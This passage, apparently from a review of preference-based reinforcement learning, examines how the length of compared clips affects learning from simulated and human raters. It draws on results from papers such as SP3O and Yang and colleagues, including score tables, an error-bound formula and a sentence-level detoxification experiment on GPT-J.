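Adikari and colleagues also compared randomly chosen pairs of clips with pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain. Choosing uncertain pairs helped, but less than lengthening the clips. They conclude that the amount of behaviour in each comparison matters more than which clips the rater sees. That follows only if the number of labels is what's limited. If the total number of steps is fixed instead, raters see the same total amount of behaviour at every clip length.

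### When length made little difference

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found that clip length had little effect, though they had expected longer clips to help. Their standard setup uses 2,000 simulated labels on 200-step clips. They repeated it with shorter clips on four tasks for a walking robot, where the maximum score is about 1,000.

| Task | 200 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps | 25 steps |
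|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 962 | 951 | 937 | 874 |
| Stand | 980 | 982 | 987 | 978 |
| Run | 504 | 497 | 491 | 495 |
| Flip | 606 | 806 | 665 | 758 |
| Average | 763 | 809 | 770 | 776 |

The 100-step clips have the highest average only because of the flipping task, where scores went up and down with no clear pattern. Without that task, the average falls steadily by 4 per cent, from 815 at 200 steps to 782 at 25 steps. Most of the decline comes from walking, where the score dropped by 9 per cent. The figures for the shorter clips are averages of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

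Yang and colleagues suggest that walking and running are repetitive, so a short clip already shows most of what matters. Their method also needs less information from the labels than most methods do. Before using any labels, they train a neural network on five million steps of recorded behaviour to learn which states follow from which actions. The network can then represent a task for this robot as a list of 100 numbers. They use the labels to find the right list and fine-tune the network, instead of training a reward model from scratch.

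The simulated rater was also well suited to testing clip length. It made no mistakes, and it rated two clips equal if their partial returns differed by less than 5 per cent of the average partial return for clips of that length. This threshold was smaller for shorter clips, whereas people might find 25-step clips harder to tell apart than 200-step clips.

Another of their experiments reduced the footage much further. It also used 2,000 labels, but drew all the pairs from a pool of 400 clips of 25 steps each, or 10,000 steps in total. The standard pairs contain up to 800,000 steps. Each row of the table gives scores averaged over four tasks.

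| Robot or environment | 200-step clips, up to 800,000 steps | 25-step clips, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 622 | 645 |
| Walking robot | 763 | 699 |
| Four-legged robot | 847 | 826 |
| Dot in a maze | 571 | 501 |

Scores fell by at most about 12 per cent with as little as an eightieth of the footage, and the cheetah did slightly better. Both the length and the variety of clips changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of length, but it shows that a pre-trained method can work with very little labelled behaviour.

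Scores fell most in the maze, where a dot starts in the top-left room and has to reach a goal in one of four rooms. They fell from 753 to 542 for the bottom-left goal and from 598 to 484 for the top-right goal. Yang and colleagues think that 25-step clips often contain too little movement to show whether the dot is heading for the goal.

For the bottom-right goal, however, the agent scored 6 with long clips and 51 with short ones, both close to failure. The recordings contained few visits to that room. Changing the clip length cannot help much if the recordings lack the behaviour that raters need to see.

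### The same number of steps at every length

*SP3O* tests clip length under a fixed budget of steps. Its algorithm trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. It assumes that a rater gives a clip of *L* steps the score

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²rₗ₋₁ + γᴸ⁻¹(Q + ξ)

The first terms are the discounted rewards of all the steps except the last. *Q* is the agent's expected return from the last step onwards if it keeps its current policy. The rater's estimate of *Q* is off by ξ, which is at most ν in either direction. The standard preference formula then uses the difference between two clips' scores.

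This rater takes the future into account, as in the regret model, but doesn't have to know the best possible behaviour. A rater watching a robot approach a goal only has to imagine it continuing in the same way. The rater would prefer that clip to one of a robot moving away, even if both robots were equally far from the goal on average.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the researchers prove that the error in estimating how good the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, is at most

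√(L ln(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

Here *N* is the number of steps the rater watches between policy updates. The first term is the noise from averaging over *N*/2*L* pairs, and the second is the rater's error about the future. Longer clips raise the first and lower the second.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so no return can exceed 10, and the rater's estimate can be off by 5. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives these limits on the error:

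| Steps per clip | Part due to the rater's estimate | Total for 10,000 steps | Total for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 2.54 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| 34 | 0.15 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| 46 | 0.04 | 1.35 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.92 | 0.61 |

The best clip length is about 34 steps with the smaller budget and 46 with the larger one, so ten times as much footage makes the best clip only about a third longer. With single-step clips, the limit stays above 5 however much footage the rater watches. If the rater's estimate were perfect, the second term would be zero and single-step clips would be best.

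In this example, clips that are too short do more harm than clips that are too long. At 10,000 steps, a 10-step clip doubles the limit on the error, while a 100-step clip raises it by half. In the earlier calculation for two walkers with a steady gap, clips that were too long did more harm, because the answers became too predictable to show the size of the gap. The *SP3O* formula leaves out this problem because it treats each clip's score as known. To approximate the scores, the algorithm asks about every pair many times. If 73 per cent of the answers favour one clip, for example, it estimates that the scores differ by 1.

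A test of the prediction used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 1,000-step episodes. It compared clips of 5 to 40 steps, in increments of 5, at six budgets ranging from one-sixteenth to twice that of the main experiment. The best clip length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts.

The results of this test were averaged over 4,000 runs, compared with 100 for the main results. The differences between clip lengths were therefore probably small relative to the variation between runs.

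The formula predicts the direction of the change better than it predicts the best length itself. With the HalfCheetah experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 90,000, it would give a best length of about 335 steps if the rater's estimate could still be off by half the largest possible return. That is far outside the range the researchers tested.

The simulated rater also used the reward that the agent actually collected in the rest of the recorded run as its estimate of the future, which no human viewer could do. If rewards are steady, the discount factor is 0.99 and the clip is far from the end of the episode, the last step and what follows it account for about 96 per cent of a 5-step clip's score and 68 per cent of a 40-step clip's score. A person who saw only five steps would have to guess nearly all of the 5-step clip's score, so the test probably makes very short clips look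 better than they would be with human raters.

Du and colleagues also kept the footage constant when they cut each episode into more parts, and the agent's loss fell as the parts got shorter. Because their raters judged only what happened within each part, very short parts avoided the errors about the future that make single steps a poor choice in the *SP3O* formula. The comparison of update lengths in *PAWS* fits neither kind of test, because it kept the labels the same and shortened only the clips used to train the policy.

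### Clips against whole trajectories

*SP3O* also tests clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps against three methods that learn from whole trajectories. At each update, every method recorded ten episodes. Online DPO and P3O compared all 45 possible pairs of episodes, and ZPG compared 25. With 1,000-step episodes, 45 pairs contain 90,000 steps. The clip method received the same number of steps, enough for 2,250 pairs of 20-step clips.

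The table shows how the average reward per step changed as the researchers lengthened the episodes.

| Robot | Clips (SP3O) | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Steady | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Steady | Fell | Steady | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

With the longest episodes, at least one of the three clip lengths beat every whole-trajectory method on each robot. This comparison slightly favours clips because testing three lengths gave them three chances to win. The methods also differ in how they update the policy. P3O is the fairest comparison because SP3O extends it to clips. P3O's results held steady on two robots and got worse on the third.

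Whole trajectories may have done worse because each label had to cover more steps. Predictable answers are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers made the simulated rater less sensitive to differences in total reward as episodes got longer, so a given gap in average reward always produced the same probability of each answer. They also left out robots that often end an episode early, for instance by falling, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where an agent can end its own episode early.

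The same researchers then used sentences as clips. They trained GPT-J, a language model from 2021, to write less toxic text in response to prompts that tend to provoke it. For each of eight prompts, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens. Online DPO and P3O compared the two complete continuations. SP3O split them into sentences and paired the sentences at random, so a pair could come from a single continuation. The program Detoxify scored the toxicity of each text from 0 to 1, and a text was preferred if its score was at least 0.05 lower than the other's.

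With 64-token continuations, the sentence method, SP3O, did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. When continuations could run to 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster than before, while the other two methods did so more slowly. The amount of text to judge was the same for all three methods, but longer continuations contain more sentences and so gave SP3O more labels. The benefit was mainly speed, since for a given reduction in toxicity, each method changed the original model about as much as it had with shorter continuations.

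Toxicity is an easy case for short clips, because an insult is usually recognisable from one sentence. If a long continuation contains a single insult, a label on the whole text counts against every sentence in it, while sentence-level labels count against only the sentence with the insult. This experiment did not test judgments that may require reading several sentences together, such as finding a mistake in an argument.

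A related choice arises when a person corrects an agent instead of comparing clips. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a driving agent whose supervisor can take over the controls. The algorithm predicts the next few states and assumes that the supervisor would make the same correction in each. In a test with a program as supervisor, the agent learned fastest when each correction was extended over four steps. Like clip length, this number determines how much behaviour a single judgment covers, although nobody watches the predicted steps.

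### Simulated raters and human ones

All the tests of clip length in this section used programs as raters. A program doesn't get tired or need time to understand a new scene. Fixed-label tests may therefore favour long clips too much, because a program doesn't forget the beginning of a clip, while fixed-step tests may overrate short clips, because starting another comparison takes a program no extra effort.

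The second problem is large in *SP3O*, where the simulated rater answered each question 50 times. The next table shows roughly how long people would take to give the answers for one policy update, under the same assumptions about speed as before.

| What the rater compares | Pairs | Answers | Hours of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-step clips | 9,000 | 450,000 | 328 |
| 20-step clips | 2,250 | 112,500 | 94 |
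| 50-step clips | 900 | 45,000 | 47 |
| Whole 1,000-step trajectories | 45 | 2,250 | 17 |

Every row contains 90,000 steps of footage, but the shortest clips take 19 times as long to label as whole trajectories. Training took 100 updates, so none of these options would be practical with human raters. The researchers acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using rules or AI systems as raters.

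A simulated rater that makes mistakes still differs from a human rater in these ways. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) combines all five failings from *B-Pref* in one rater, but none of them makes the rater slower on an unfamiliar scene or less careful after an hour of work.

People's standards can also change as they rate, unlike those of a simulated rater with a fixed reward function. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored agents in real time as the agents played three games. The same person often gave very different scores to stretches of nearly identical behaviour at least 100 steps apart. Comparing two clips side by side may reduce this problem, because the rater can apply the same standard to both.

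Some of the same papers also use human labels, but each dataset has only one clip length. In *LEMUR*, the researchers labelled 50-step clips themselves. Each gave 200 labels in less than 30 minutes, or under nine seconds per label, so 50-step clips are workable for people who know the task. Nobody labelled shorter or longer clips for comparison.

Yang and colleagues used existing human labels on 25-step clips of a robot arm pressing a button and on 100-step clips of a robot hand turning a pen. They found that 60 per cent of the labels in one pen dataset and 55 per cent in the other contradicted the true reward. With about 100 labels in each, neither figure is clearly different from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The clips may have been too long to follow or too short to show whether the pen would reach its target, or the raters may have cared about something the reward leaves out.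 We can't tell which explanation is right from labels at a single clip length.
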